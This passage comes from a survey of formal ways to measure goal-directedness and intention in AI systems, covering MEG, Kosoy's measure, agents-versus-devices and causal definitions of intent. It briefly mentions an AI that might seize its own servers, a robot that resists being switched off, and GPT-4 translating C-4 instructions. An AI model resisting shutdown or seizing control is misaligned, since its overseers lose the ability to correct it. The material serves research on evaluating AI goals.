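| Turning whenever there is a wall in front | 20.09 | 45.55 |
| Towards one balloon, then off to another | 64.49 | 30.30 |
| 100 random moves | 141.64 | 144.11 |

The straight path is about 940 times as probable under the agent family as under the device family. The detour to the blue balloon was nearly twice as long as necessary, but the odds in favour of an agent were still almost 100,000 to 1, because the balloon was hard to reach and simple reactions explain the path badly. So the method can recognise a goal even when a system pursues it inefficiently.

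To explain the change of target, the researchers had to assume that an agent can switch goals, with a probability that shrinks as the path goes on. Without this assumption, the agent score was 92.14, and the device explanation would have scored better.

Two of the results are weaker than they look. Orseau and colleagues say that one might be tempted to describe the triangle turning at walls as wanting to avoid them, but that a simple reactive rule makes this description unnecessary. However, avoiding walls was not among the four goals, so the calculation did not include that explanation. For the random moves, the method gave a probability of 0.92 that they came from a device. Predicting each of the four moves with probability 1/4 would have scored 138.6, better than either family. The 0.92 therefore compares two poor explanations, and the method cannot reject both.

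A more general version would allow every device and every utility function that a computer can run, and halve an explanation's weight for each extra bit in its program. Orseau and colleagues point out a flaw in this version. A device can contain an interpreter that reads any utility function and plans for it, so describing a system as an agent can never shorten the explanation by more than the interpreter's fixed length.

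They also suggest penalising computing time. This creates the opposite problem, because the planning in agent descriptions is not penalised, so everything may look like an agent. One correction they propose is to count the length of each utility function twice, but they don't explain why twice is the right amount.

### Counting the policies that do as well

Vanessa Kosoy, who works on a mathematical theory of intelligent agents, compares a system with random policies rather than with devices. *Infra-Bayesian physicalism* defines the intelligence of a program $G$ relative to a baseline mixture of policies, a prior and a loss function, which gives lower numbers to preferred outcomes. With a utility function $U$ instead of a loss, and $\xi$ for the baseline, the formula is

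$$g(G \mid U) = -\log \Pr_{\pi \in \xi}\left[\,U(\lceil G \rceil, \pi) \ge U(\lceil G \rceil, G^*)\,\right].$$

Here $G^*$ is the policy that the program carries out, and $\lceil G \rceil$ is the boundary between the program and the rest of the world. The formula depends on the probability that a random policy, put in the program's place, would do at least as well. It has the same form as Yudkowsky's measure, with policies in place of outcomes. The formula includes the boundary because a goal may refer to the system itself. "Maximise my own happiness" means something different for each program, unlike "maximise Alice's happiness".

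To find out how agent-like the program is, Kosoy subtracts the utility function's Kolmogorov complexity, $K(U)$:

$$g(G \mid U) - K(U).$$

Suppose a drone has no sensors, and its policy is a list of five turns with four options each. There are 1,024 such lists, and the baseline makes them equally likely. If only one list leads to the customer's door, a drone that gets there scores 10 bits for the goal of reaching the door. If this goal takes 6 bits to state, the net score is 4 bits. The trivial goal of making exactly those five turns also scores 10 bits, but it takes 10 bits to state, so its net score is 0.

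The same quantities give the relative probabilities of the candidate goals. A utility function's probability is proportional to $2^{-K(U)}$ divided by the chance that a random policy does as well, so each extra bit of net score doubles the probability. Reaching the door scores 4 bits more than making those exact turns, so it is 16 times as probable.

The penalty for complexity works only with a suitable baseline. A drone might make 1,000 left-or-right turns, all generated by a 200-bit program. If the baseline treats all sequences of turns as equally likely, the goal of "doing what this program does" scores 1,000 bits and takes only about 200 bits to state, so this trivial goal gets a net score of about 800 bits. *Infra-Bayesian physicalism* avoids this by recommending a baseline that favours simple policies. Such a baseline gives the drone's policy a probability of at least roughly $2^{-200}$,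 so the goal scores no more than about 200 bits, and the penalty cancels it.

Kosoy's *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* (2023) gives a later version of the measure that does not take a utility function or a prior as input. It searches for the utility function and prior that best explain a policy, which means that the policy does well by that utility function under that prior, with a penalty for the complexity of both.

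A policy that a computer can run scores at most about the length of its shortest description. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* therefore suggests reading the score as the number of bits in a policy's description that contribute to its agency. The score is infinite for AIXI, Marcus Hutter's idealised agent, which maximises expected utility over all computable environments and could not run on any real computer.

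A program that tries every possible plan and picks the best can be very short, so this ceiling forces its score to be low, even though it is about as goal-directed as a program can be. Such a planner is impressive because of how much computation it does, which Kolmogorov complexity ignores. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* says that a measure that accounts for computing resources will probably replace Kolmogorov complexity.

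One advantage of Kosoy's measure over the one in *Universal Intelligence* is that it depends less on the choice of universal machine, which is roughly the programming language that determines which descriptions are short. Changing the language shifts Kosoy's score by at most a constant, but no such limit holds for the older measure. The constant matters little for a system that scores thousands of bits, though it could easily decide the result for the drone with a net score of 4 bits.

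Even a high score would not guarantee that only one goal fits the behaviour. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* says that there is no canonical way to ascribe a utility function to a rock, but Kosoy expects the ascribed utility function to become more stable as a policy becomes more agentic. Kosoy conjectured that if the same policy is ideal for two utility functions, the two must be equivalent in a certain local sense. This is false as stated, though other versions might be true, so Kosoy still lacks the theorem needed to support the hope that behaviour can reveal goals.

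### Fitting a utility function to behaviour

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, follow Dennett more literally. They measure how well one can predict a system's actions by assuming that it is optimising a utility function, and call this measure maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG).

A utility function alone predicts only what a perfect optimiser would do, so the researchers also need a model of imperfect ones. For every average utility that some policy can achieve, they take the most random policy that achieves it, which avoids assuming anything about the system except how well it does. These policies range from the worst possible performance, through pure chance, to the best. For a single decision, each policy chooses an action with a probability proportional to $\exp(\beta \times \text{expected utility})$, where $\beta$ measures how strongly utility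 influences the choice and is 0 for pure chance.

The score for a policy $\pi$ comes from the member of the set that predicts it best:

$$\mathrm{MEG}_U(\pi) = \max_{\pi^{\text{maxent}} \in \Pi_U^{\text{maxent}}} \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_{D}\left(\log \pi^{\text{maxent}}(D \mid \mathbf{Pa}_D) - \log \frac{1}{|\mathrm{dom}(D)|}\right)\right].$$

Here $\Pi_U^{\text{maxent}}$ is the set of policies just described, $D$ ranges over the system's decisions, $\mathbf{Pa}_D$ is the information available at each decision, and $|\mathrm{dom}(D)|$ is the number of options. The second logarithm is the score for guessing at random, so MEG measures how much better the utility function predicts the system's decisions than random guessing does.

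MacDermott and colleagues give the example of a mouse that sees a piece of cheese, equally often on its left and on its right, and moves one way or the other. The utility is 1 for getting the cheese and −1 for missing it. Suppose the mouse goes towards the cheese 80% of the time. The best-fitting policy has $\beta = \log 2 \approx 0.69$ and also goes towards the cheese 80% of the time. Its average log probability is

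$$0.8 \log 0.8 + 0.2 \log 0.2 \approx -0.50.$$

Random guessing gives $\log \tfrac{1}{2} \approx -0.69$, so the mouse's score is 0.19. A mouse that always goes to the cheese scores 0.69, which is the maximum for one decision with two options. A mouse that always turns left finds the cheese half the time and scores 0. A mouse that always runs away from the cheese also scores 0.69, because a negative $\beta$ predicts its moves perfectly. The researchers defend this by saying they are measuring how unlikely a performance is to be an accident. They add that such a policy could get a negative score instead.

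Multiplying a utility function by a constant leaves MEG unchanged, because $\beta$ shrinks to compensate. This avoids a difficulty that *Towards Measures of Optimisation* had with numerical utilities.

#### Keeping the actions out of the target

When nobody knows what a system might be optimising, MacDermott and colleagues take the highest score over a class of utility functions. The trivial-target objection applies again, since some utility function will reward exactly what the system did. Kosoy penalises complexity to prevent this, whereas MacDermott and colleagues let the utility function depend only on target variables that the analyst picks. These might include whether a mouse gets the cheese, but not the moves it makes.

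This works for the mouse that always turns left. Any utility function that depends only on the cheese gives it a score of 0. But if the analyst adds the mouse's final position to the target, a utility function that rewards being on the left predicts every move, and the score rises to 0.69. The position reveals the move, so leaving out the move itself doesn't help. MacDermott and colleagues accept that the choice of variables matters a great deal. Any deterministic policy is maximally goal-directed towards its own actions, so they see little point in measuring how goal-directed a language model is towards the text it writes.

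If a system can affect a distant target only through nearer variables, it provably scores at least as high on goal-directedness for those variables as for the target. An agent with goals for next week must therefore also look goal-directed about tomorrow. This helps anyone who can't watch a system for long, but it also means that a high score for tomorrow's state doesn't show whether the system wants that state for its own sake.

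#### Experiments on a cliff

The experiments used a 4-by-10 grid with a cliff along the top row. The policy started in the top left corner and had to reach the top right. It lost 1 point for each step and 10 for a cliff square, and gained 10 for reaching the goal. With probability 0.3, wind pushed it one square above where its move would have taken it. The researchers scored each policy for both the actual reward and the best-fitting utility function a small neural network could find.

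They first tried policies that acted at random on a fraction $\varepsilon$ of their steps:

| Fraction of random steps | Score for the actual reward | Score for the best-fitting utility |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.4 | 26.1 |
| 0.3 | 0.95 | 11.0 |
| 0.5 | 0.20 | 2.9 |
| 0.9 | 0.008 | 0.091 |

The scores fall as the policies become more random, as expected. The first figure for the actual reward is surprisingly low compared with the second experiment, where policies with no random steps scored between 16.8 and 37.8. The model of imperfection probably explains much of the gap. MEG's comparison policies rarely make mistakes that lose much reward, while a policy that slips at random is as likely to slip beside the cliff as anywhere else. *Agents and Devices* assumes instead that all mistakes are equally likely. Any method for inferring goals from imperfect behaviour includes assumptions about how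 agents make mistakes, and the score depends on those assumptions.

For the second experiment, the researchers extended the goal from one square to as many as four and tested the best policy for each size:

| Number of goal squares | Score for the actual reward | Score for the best-fitting utility |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37.8 | 34.3 |
| 2 | 21.4 | 32.1 |
| 3 | 16.8 | 33.6 |
| 4 | 18.9 | 35.4 |

MacDermott and colleagues report that the score for the actual reward decreased as the task became easier. The score did fall up to three goal squares, but it rose slightly with the fourth. They explain the overall fall by saying that success at an easy task is weaker evidence of deliberate optimisation. The score for the best-fitting utility stayed high because the policies always headed for the nearest goal squares, so they looked like strong optimisers of a narrower goal that they had not been given.

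With a single goal square, the best-fitting utility function the search found scored lower than the actual reward. If the network can represent the actual reward, the best fit should score at least as high, but the search can stop at a worse one. A low score may therefore mean only that the search failed. MacDermott and colleagues also warn that a system can look undirected because the analyst did not think to measure the variable it is optimising.

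### Testing language models

A language model can fail at a task because it isn't pursuing the goal or because it can't reach it. Tom Everitt, who helped develop MEG, and colleagues tried to separate these explanations in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025). According to Rajcic and Søgaard, the researchers estimate a model's capabilities in controlled settings, work out the best performance possible with those capabilities, and compare it with the model's actual performance on the full task. The difference shows how readily the model uses the abilities it has.

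Suppose a language model plans deliveries, which requires looking up three addresses per trip. If it gets 90% of addresses right when it looks them up one at a time, it should get all three right on about 73% of trips. If it does so on only 50% of trips, the errors on single addresses do not explain the shortfall. Everitt and colleagues found that most of the models they tested fell short in this way, and that encouraging prompts made only a moderate difference.

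The comparison is fair only if the separate tests cover every ability that the full task requires. Keeping track of three addresses at once may be a separate skill, and a model that lacks it would wrongly appear unwilling to do the full task.

These tests also take the goal from the prompt. They measure how fully a model pursues that goal, so a model with a strong goal of its own could get a low score. Arghal and colleagues also assigned a goal in their 2026 maze experiments, but by looking at individual moves, they noticed the useless key that kept attracting the model.

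### Does the goal depend on the observer?

Whoever applies any of these methods must choose inputs such as a list of goals, a baseline or a set of target variables. These choices are one reason Rajcic and Søgaard doubt that goal-directedness can be measured objectively. They also point out that on Dennett's account, several interpretations of the same system can be equally valid if each predicts well in its own context. They think a researcher who starts from that account and then claims to have measured a property of the system has tacitly assumed that the system really has goals.

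Rajcic and Søgaard support this with some odd cases. A stone that cannot move does equally well at getting cheese under every policy available to it. A mouse in a maze with a black hole ends up in the hole whichever way it runs, so running at random looks the same as pursuing black holes. These cases are weak objections to MEG. MacDermott and colleagues prove that a system scores 0 for any goal it can't affect, and Rajcic and Søgaard concede that this may already deal with the stone. They reply that 0 is then also the highest possible score, so that all behaviours are equally directed. But a score of 0 here means that the behaviour provides no evidence about the goal, which is correct for a stone.

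In another case, two mice want the same piece of cheese. If one mouse sees the other turn away, its best move depends on whether its rival is bluffing or has a poor sense of smell. Each mouse may have to reason about the other's reasoning, and the calculation soon becomes too large to carry out. An analyst can make it manageable by treating the second mouse as part of the first one's environment, but the score then applies only to the first mouse when it faces that rival. This limits the score's usefulness for AI systems that deal with people and with each other.

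Looking inside a system may not reveal its goal. Rajcic and Søgaard trained up to 1,000 small neural networks, each on one of two simple classification tasks, and then trained a classifier to tell from a network's weights which task it had learned. The classifier did no better than chance. They argue that many different settings of the weights can implement the same goal, so a goal leaves no recognisable mark on them. The experiment only weakly supports such a broad claim, because sorting points into two groups is barely a goal and a different kind of classifier might have succeeded. Someone could also probably have told the networks apart from their behaviour, by giving them points from both tasks and seeing which ones they sorted correctly.

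A goal can also depend on something outside the system. Rajcic and Søgaard imagine a mouse that has learned to find cheese but is aware only of looking for something yellow. Nothing inside the mouse refers to cheese as such, and whether its goal is cheese depends partly on which things around it are yellow.

Rajcic and Søgaard propose instead to put AI systems in realistic simulations with other agents and watch what they do, without first deciding what their goals are. Researchers could then study features such as persistence directly. Rajcic and Søgaard acknowledge that people's use of AI keeps changing, so a simulation that is realistic now may not be later.

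A measurement that depends on a frame of reference can still be objective if the observer states the frame. A car's speed relative to the road differs from its speed relative to a lorry, but both are facts. Orseau and colleagues propose what they call a "relative definition of agency" because the answer depends on the observer's background knowledge, but anyone who uses their lists of goals and devices will get the same scores. More evidence also reduces the influence of the starting weights. If the drone flies to 50 different addresses as ordered, it will hardly matter whether the observer began with 4 possible houses or 100.

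This reply also counters part of the argument from granularity. To learn whether a mouse wants cheese in general or only mozzarella, a researcher can offer it cheddar. If two descriptions of a goal predict different behaviour in some situation, a researcher can distinguish them by putting the system in that situation. But for an advanced AI, the situation might be one in which it could seize control of the servers it runs on, and nobody can safely run that test for real. Until such a situation arises, two very different goals may fit all the evidence equally well, and the observer will have to rely on assumptions to choose between them.

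Rajcic and Søgaard are open to the view that the measures have practical value, provided that researchers state the assumptions and use the measures only in suitable settings. In practice, this puts them fairly close to Orseau and colleagues, who made the dependence on the observer part of their definition.

### Whose model of the environment

To say which actions serve a goal, each method needs a model of what those actions lead to. The source of this model largely determines how close the method stays to an outcome-based definition:

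| Method | Where the model of the environment comes from |
|---|---|
| *Agents and Devices*, as tested | The true layout of the grid |
| MEG | The actual environment, in which the analyst must be able to run other policies |
| The 2025 language model tests | The actual task, with an allowance for measured capabilities |
| Kosoy's measure for programs | A prior that the evaluator chooses |
| Kosoy's 2023 measure | A prior inferred together with the utility function |

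MEG remains largely outcome-based. It measures a system's choices across many situations, so a single lucky result has little effect on the score, but it uses the real environment to calculate what each choice achieves. For example, a mouse whose sense of smell is reversed always runs away from the cheese while trying to reach it. MEG gives this mouse the full 0.69, and the version with a negative sign classes it as avoiding cheese. The tests in *Agents and Devices* have the same limitation, although the general theory behind them allows an agent to start with an imperfect model and learn. An observer could use the drone's own map in the calculation, but would first have to find out what the map contains.

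With the language model tests, the researchers come slightly closer to judging a model by its intentions. If a model often misreads maps, they can count this as a limit on its capabilities and expect less of it. But they still judge its success by what happens in the actual task.

Kosoy's measure for programs replaces the actual environment with the evaluator's prior. An agent with a different prior will then look silly, as Martín Soto noted in the discussion of *Frankfurt-style counterexamples for definitions of optimization*. The 2023 version is the only one of the five designed to infer the system's own prior, which makes it intention-based. If delivery with a wrong map and sabotage with a correct one explain the drone's flights equally well, the measure favours whichever pair of goal and map has the shorter description.

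## Defining intention with causal models

A utility function ranks outcomes, but it doesn't show which of an action's effects were the agent's reason for acting. Ward and colleagues give the example of Bob, who burns down his garage to collect the insurance money. The fire also destroys Alice's car, as Bob knew it would. He knowingly caused both results, but he intended only to get the money, and the loss of the car was a side effect. Ward and colleagues set out to define this direct intent. The law also has a looser notion, indirect intent, which covers side effects that a person is almost certain will occur.

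### Bob's choice as a causal model

A structural causal model describes a situation with variables and equations. Each equation gives the value of one variable from the variables that directly influence it. Ward and colleagues use a version called a structural causal influence model. It adds a decision variable, which has no equation because the agent chooses how to set it, and utility variables, whose expected total the agent tries to maximise. Background variables represent chance, and a "setting" is one assignment of values to all of them.

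Bob is deciding whether to light a fire. If he does, the garage burns, which causes the insurer to pay, and the fire also spreads to the car. The model's graph has an arrow from each variable to the ones it directly influences. One path runs from the fire through the garage and the payment to Bob's utility, and another runs through the car. The payment is worth 100 to Bob, the loss of the garage −20, the effort and risk of arson −10, and the loss of the car −10, because he likes Alice. Lighting the fire is therefore worth 60 and doing nothing is worth 0, so he lights it.

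An intervention replaces some of the equations and leaves the rest unchanged. For example, it could make the insurer pay whether or not the garage burns.

A causal model can represent the world as it is or as the agent believes it to be. Ward and colleagues define intention in terms of the agent's beliefs, so their definition is intention-based.

### Guaranteeing the outcome

Under their definition, an agent intends to cause an outcome if, were another action guaranteed to cause it too, that action would be at least as good for the agent. Bob's only other action is to do nothing. The test therefore compares the 60 he gets from arson with what he would get by doing nothing if some outcome were guaranteed:

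| Guaranteed even if Bob does nothing | Utility of doing nothing | At least 60? |
|---|---|---|
| No outcome | 0 | No |
| The insurer pays | 100 | Yes |
| The garage burns | 80 | Yes |
| Alice's car is destroyed | −10 | No |
| The insurer pays and the car is destroyed | 90 | Yes |

Bob intends to get the payment, because he would have no reason to light the fire if the insurer were going to pay anyway. He also intends to burn the garage, which is his means of getting paid. He doesn't intend to destroy the car, because he would still light the fire for the money if the car were going to be destroyed anyway. The last row passes the test, but that doesn't make the car's destruction intended, because the definition counts only sets of outcomes from which nothing can be removed, and the payment passes without the car.

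The definition needs sets of outcomes because people often act for several reasons at once. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018), in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*, imagine that Louis plants a bomb where Rufus and Sibella are having lunch. Each death is worth 50 to him and going to jail is worth −200. If he puts the chance of jail at one in five, planting the bomb is worth 60. If one death were guaranteed whatever he did, doing nothing would be worth only 50 and he would still plant the bomb, so a test of single outcomes would imply that he intended neither death. If both were guaranteed, doing nothing would be worth 100 and he would not plant the bomb, so he intends both.

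Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner defined intention in two steps. First, an agent intends to affect a set of variables if some other action would be at least as good if those variables still took the values that the chosen action gives them, and no smaller set meets this condition. Second, the agent intends to bring about the values of those variables that it likes best among those it considers possible. Under this definition, a surgeon whose patient dies in a risky operation intended to affect whether the patient lived, but did not intend the death.

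Ward and colleagues keep the first step but object to the second. Their example is an algorithm that recommends videos and gets utility when the user keeps watching. Sometimes the user falls asleep with the app running, which is the best outcome for the algorithm, although it cannot make anyone fall asleep. Under the 2018 definition, the algorithm intends the user to "watch" only when the user is asleep. It does not intend an awake user to watch, even though it chose the videos to keep the user watching.

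### The full definition

To correct this, Ward and colleagues judge intention separately in each setting. An agent that follows policy $\pi$ intentionally causes the outcomes of a set of variables $\mathbf{O}$ in setting $e$ if three conditions hold:

1. $\mathbf{O}$ is part of a set of variables $\mathbf{Y}$. Each variable in $\mathbf{Y}$ has its own set of settings, and $e$ is among the settings for every variable in $\mathbf{O}$.
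2. There is an alternative policy $\hat\pi$ that would be at least as good as $\pi$ if each variable in $\mathbf{Y}$ took, in its own settings, the value it has under $\pi$.
3. Removing anything from $\mathbf{Y}$, or from any of the sets of settings, would make condition 2 fail.

Writing $\mathbf{W}$ for all the sets of settings together, condition 2 is

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_{U} U\Big] \;\le\; \mathbb{E}_{\hat\pi}\Big[\sum_{U} U_{\mathbf{Y}_{\pi}\mid\mathbf{W}}\Big].$$

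The left side is the utility the agent expects from its own policy. The right side is the utility it would expect from the alternative if the outcomes in $\mathbf{Y}$ were guaranteed.

Suppose there is a 10% chance that the insurer will pay Bob by mistake, whatever he does. Guaranteeing the payment in the settings without the mistake is enough to make doing nothing worth 100, so condition 3 removes the setting with the mistake. If the insurer makes the mistake, Bob gets his money but does not intentionally cause the payment. The same reasoning excludes the sleeping user.

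Condition 3 can remove too many settings. Suppose the insurer never makes mistakes, but Bob's claim goes to a lenient assessor with probability 0.9 and to a strict one with probability 0.1, and both would pay. Guaranteeing the payment only when the assessor is lenient already makes doing nothing worth 90, which is more than 60. Condition 3 therefore removes the setting with the strict assessor, so if Bob gets that assessor, the definition implies that he did not intentionally cause the payment. This can't be right, because he burned the garage for the money whoever handled the claim. It also conflicts with a principle Ward and colleagues accept, that an intended result must be foreseeable but need not be likely.

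Both definitions compare the agent's choice with a reference set of alternatives picked by the analyst, so what counts as intended depends on that set. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner describe someone who takes a job that pays $1,000 and impresses his girlfriend. He intends both to earn the money and to impress her if the alternative is not working, but only to impress her if the alternative is another job at the same pay.

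The choice of variables also affects what counts as intended. If the model of Bob's fire has a single variable for "the garage and the car burn", guaranteeing that outcome makes doing nothing worth 70, so Bob intends to destroy Alice's car after all. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner found the same problem in a version of the trolley case, where someone diverts a runaway trolley so that it hits one man and stops before reaching five others. That person intends only to hit the man if the model has separate variables for hitting and killing him, but intends to kill him if one variable covers both. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner think the single variable is appropriate if the person can't imagine the man surviving. This seems a sensible rule, but applying it to an AI would require knowing which outcomes the AI's own model represents separately.

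### Causes, means and incentives

Ward and colleagues prove that if an agent intentionally causes an outcome, its decision is an actual cause of that outcome in its own model of the world. Roughly, a decision is an actual cause if the outcome would not have happened without it, possibly with some other facts held fixed. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner illustrate the need to hold facts fixed with an example in which Suzy breaks a bottle with a rock while Billy stands ready to throw his if she doesn't. If Suzy hadn't thrown, Billy would have broken the bottle. But if we hold fixed the fact that Billy didn't throw, the bottle would have survived without Suzy's throw, so she caused it to break.

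An agent cannot intend an outcome that it believes it can't affect. The proof uses condition 3, which excludes any setting where the outcome would be the same under the alternative policy, because guaranteeing the outcome there changes nothing. Daniel Filan's Go player, who doesn't know that a master is waiting behind him, does intend to win, because in his own model the result depends on his moves.

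The definition also gives a sensible result for the pizza drone with the wrong map. Given the drone's beliefs, dropping the pizza was worth 4.5. If a delivery were guaranteed whenever the yard was below, going home would be worth 9.5, which is more than dropping the pizza, so the drone intends to deliver. If a pizza in traffic were guaranteed whenever the highway was below, going home would be worth only −5, so the drone doesn't intend that outcome. The highway is in fact below, so the drone intentionally causes nothing on this flight. Its intention to deliver applies only to the settings it wrongly thought likely, where the yard is below.

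The graph alone can rule out some intentions. An agent can intentionally cause an outcome only if a path of arrows leads from its decision to that outcome and on to its utility. If Bob didn't care about Alice's car, no arrow would lead from the car to his utility, so he couldn't have intended to destroy it. But such a path doesn't prove intention. For any graph with one, the agent intends the outcome under some equations and probabilities, which may not be the actual ones. Bob does care about the car, so the path exists, but he still doesn't intend to destroy it.

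These are also the criteria for an instrumental control incentive, an earlier formal notion of an instrumental goal, which an agent pursues as a means to something else. Ward and colleagues give the example of a coffee-fetching robot that intends to get the beans, work the machine and resist anyone who tries to switch it off first. It intends each of these steps because it could skip any step whose outcome was already guaranteed.

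Intentions and incentives can still differ. An agent has an incentive to control a variable if changing its decision's effect on that variable alone would change its utility. Bob's utility would be 70 instead of 60 if he could burn the garage and spare the car. He therefore has an incentive to control what happens to the car, but he does not intend to destroy it.

### Testing AI systems

Nobody can observe utilities like Bob's directly in a neural network, so Ward and colleagues add a behavioural version of the definition. A system behaviourally intends an outcome if it changes its policy once the outcome is guaranteed, again with the smallest sets that produce a change. The proof that the two versions agree assumes that the agent responds optimally to every intervention and abandons its original policy when another becomes equally good. If such an agent switches after a guarantee, the new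 policy must be at least as good as the old one, which is condition 2. Conversely, if condition 2 holds, the agent will switch.

They applied this version to agents that other researchers had trained on CoinRun, a video game in which the player collects a coin while avoiding obstacles. One agent had trained only on levels with the coin at the far right. When they put a coin directly in front of this agent, it kept running to the end of the level. Because it did not adapt when getting the coin was guaranteed, by this test it had not intended to get the coin. An agent trained with coins in many places did change course.

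This is good evidence that the coin alone was not the first agent's reason for running right. Ward and colleagues note that a full test is infeasible because it would check every set of outcomes that includes the coin. An agent that wanted coins but could recognise them only at the end of a level would also have run past this coin.

Ward and colleagues also tested GPT-4, a language model from OpenAI. When a user wrote that they might be having a heart attack and asked about chewing aspirin, the model told them to call for emergency help and not to treat themselves. When the user added that an ambulance was on the way, it recommended the aspirin. The researchers take this as evidence that GPT-4 intended the user to get medical help.

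In another test, GPT-4 had the goal of making the user say "banana". It hinted at a long yellow fruit until the user mentioned a banana, and then stopped. When a user mentioned an apple instead, it kept giving hints, which shows that it was not just reacting to any mention of fruit. When told that the user would say "banana" only after "monkey", the model first worked towards "monkey" and then towards "banana".

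Ward and colleagues report these tests as individual exchanges without success rates, so the tests show how to apply the definition but not how reliable it is. Ward and colleagues counted any change in a reply's meaning as a change of policy, but in *Towards a Theory of AI Personhood*, Ward (2025) notes that language models may adapt for seemingly arbitrary reasons, such as irrelevant features of a prompt.

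One of the GPT-4 tests shows how the behavioural test can mislead. A user asked GPT-4 to translate French instructions for making the explosive C-4 into English, and it did. When the user added "I already know how to make C-4", it refused. Taken at face value, the behavioural test implies that GPT-4 had intended to teach the user to make explosives. Ward and colleagues suggest that the model may not have recognised what it was translating until the user named it. Alternatively, it may have known all along, and the added sentence changed how it weighed helpfulness against harmlessness. A better control would be to add "I don't know how to make C-4". If the model still refused, the mention of C-4 would explain the change, rather than the user already knowing how to make it.

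### Agents as systems that would adapt

The behavioural test builds on the definition of agency in *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022), in which an agent is a system that would change its policy if its actions had different effects. A rock may be exactly the right size to block a pipe, but it is not an agent, because it would not change if the pipe were wider. Kenton and colleagues think this definition improves on the approach of *Agents and Devices*, which considers only what a system actually does and so might mistake the rock for an agent.

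The main example is a mouse on ice that can go left or right. It ends up on the side it chose with probability 0.75 and otherwise slips to the other side. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9. The mouse therefore finds the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7 if it chooses right, and 0.3 if it chooses left. If an experimenter moves the cheese so that it is on the right with probability 0.1, these two results swap, and a mouse that knows about the change goes left. It should also go left if the cheese is still on the right with probability 0.9 but the mouse slips with probability 0.75.

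Kenton and colleagues find agents by experiment. They pair each variable with a "mechanism" variable that controls how it depends on its causes. The mouse's decision is paired with its decision rule, and its position is paired with the chance of slipping. The experimenter changes one mechanism at a time, in a way the mouse can learn about, and checks whether the decision rule changes. The experimenter can also cut links between variables to tell ends from means. When the mouse's position no longer affects whether it gets cheese, the mouse stops responding to changes in how slippery the ice is, which shows that position mattered to it only as a means. They prove that this procedure recovers the correct graph of decisions and utilities under five assumptions, including that agents choose optimally in every situation and never switch between equally good rules without a reason.

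If someone turns the yard into a highway without telling the pizza drone, it carries on as before, but it adapts if someone also updates its map. Kenton and colleagues consider only changes that the system knows about, so a wrong map does not stop the drone from being an agent.

Levine's thermostat doesn't adapt when it is rewired to an air conditioner, so on this definition it isn't an agent. Its designers would have built it differently had they known about the rewiring, so the thermostat together with the process that created it is an agent. Kenton and colleagues make a similar distinction for most systems trained by reinforcement learning, meaning training by reward. The training process is an agent, but the finished policy generally is not, because it no longer learns. This is hard to reconcile with using the CoinRun tests to ascribe intentions to finished policies. A finished policy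 can still respond to a coin it sees, but it may only be following a fixed rule. GPT-4 fits the definition better, because a language model can adapt to new information in its prompt.

The definition can expose mistakes in safety arguments. One proposal was to reward recommendation systems for the clicks that a model of the user predicts, rather than for actual clicks, so that the systems would have no incentive to change people's opinions. Kenton and colleagues point out that developers usually build such a model from past data on users. If people responded differently to recommendations, the data would change, which would change the predictions and then the system's policy. So the system does adapt to how its recommendations influence people, although the original graph did not show this.

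MacDermott and colleagues, whose own measure developed from this work, object that Kenton and colleagues never define what makes a variable a mechanism. The same mouse can be modelled with mechanism variables or, equivalently, without them, and the procedure finds an agent only in the first model. They also consider the procedure theoretical rather than practical. Miehling, Ramamurthy and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory*, adopt the definition but treat agency as a matter of degree. They grade a system on how it generates actions, models their outcomes and adapts, with thermostats at the bottom and humans at the top.

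### Intention as a probability

Cano Córdoba (2025), in *Towards Responsible AI*, measures intention without asking what a system would do if an outcome were guaranteed. The setting is a Markov decision process, which consists of states, actions and the probability that each action leads from one state to another. For a given outcome, such as a collision, let $P_{\max}$ be the highest probability of reaching it under any allowed policy, $P_{\min}$ the lowest and $P_\pi$ the probability under the system's own policy. Then

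$$\text{agency} = P_{\max} - P_{\min}, \qquad \text{intention quotient} = \frac{P_\pi - P_{\min}}{P_{\max} - P_{\min}}.$$

If a car could make the probability of a collision as high as 0.9 or as low as 0.1, and its policy results in a probability of 0.7, its agency is 0.8 and its intention quotient is 0.75. Over a series of states, the quotient is an average that gives more weight to states where the car had more agency.

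In a simulation, a car hit a pedestrian near a puddle while a parked truck blocked the view. The quotient was 0.73, but the agency was only 0.18 because the car could do little to change the result. Cano Córdoba required a quotient of at least 0.75 and an agency of at least 0.5 for a finding of intent, so the evidence was insufficient. Cano Córdoba then varied the puddle, the visibility and the pedestrian's caution. Adding 20 such variations raised the quotient to 0.84 and the agency to 0.50, enough for a finding of intent. The finding was correct, because Cano Córdoba had programmed the car to hit the pedestrian if it got the chance. In a comparison of three cars, this one scored 0.86, a reckless car that ignored pedestrians scored 0.53 and a cautious one scored 0.14.

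An advantage of this approach is that the system need not act optimally. Cano Córdoba allows for policies that are suboptimal because training stopped early, the system has several goals, or its model of the world is inaccurate.

The drawback of this approach is that it ignores the agent's beliefs. Cano Córdoba gives the example of a car that misreads 30 km/h signs as 80 and speeds up. Under this approach, the car shows evidence of intentional speeding, although it is trying to obey the limit. Cano Córdoba accepts this because, for other road users, the faulty car is equivalent to a malicious one.

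The measure also fails to separate aims from side effects. Bob could have made the destruction of Alice's car certain or impossible, and he made it certain, so his quotient for destroying it and his agency are both 1. Varying the circumstances would help only if some variations separated the fire from the car, such as a night when Alice has parked down the road, but the automatic methods in the thesis keep only variations that still end in the harm. Despite the word "intention", this is therefore an outcome-based measure of how far a system's policy promotes a result.

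### When the agent chooses badly

Ward and colleagues acknowledge that their approach assumes a system uses a causal model in a robustly optimal way, and that it is unclear how far language models do this. The two versions of their definition fail in different ways when a system does not.

Suppose Bob thinks he will probably get caught, so he values arson at −5, but he is desperate for money and lights the fire anyway. Doing nothing is already better even if no outcome is guaranteed, so the empty set of outcomes satisfies condition 2, and condition 3 then excludes every larger set. Under the full definition, Bob therefore intends nothing, although most people would say he intended to get the money and chose badly.

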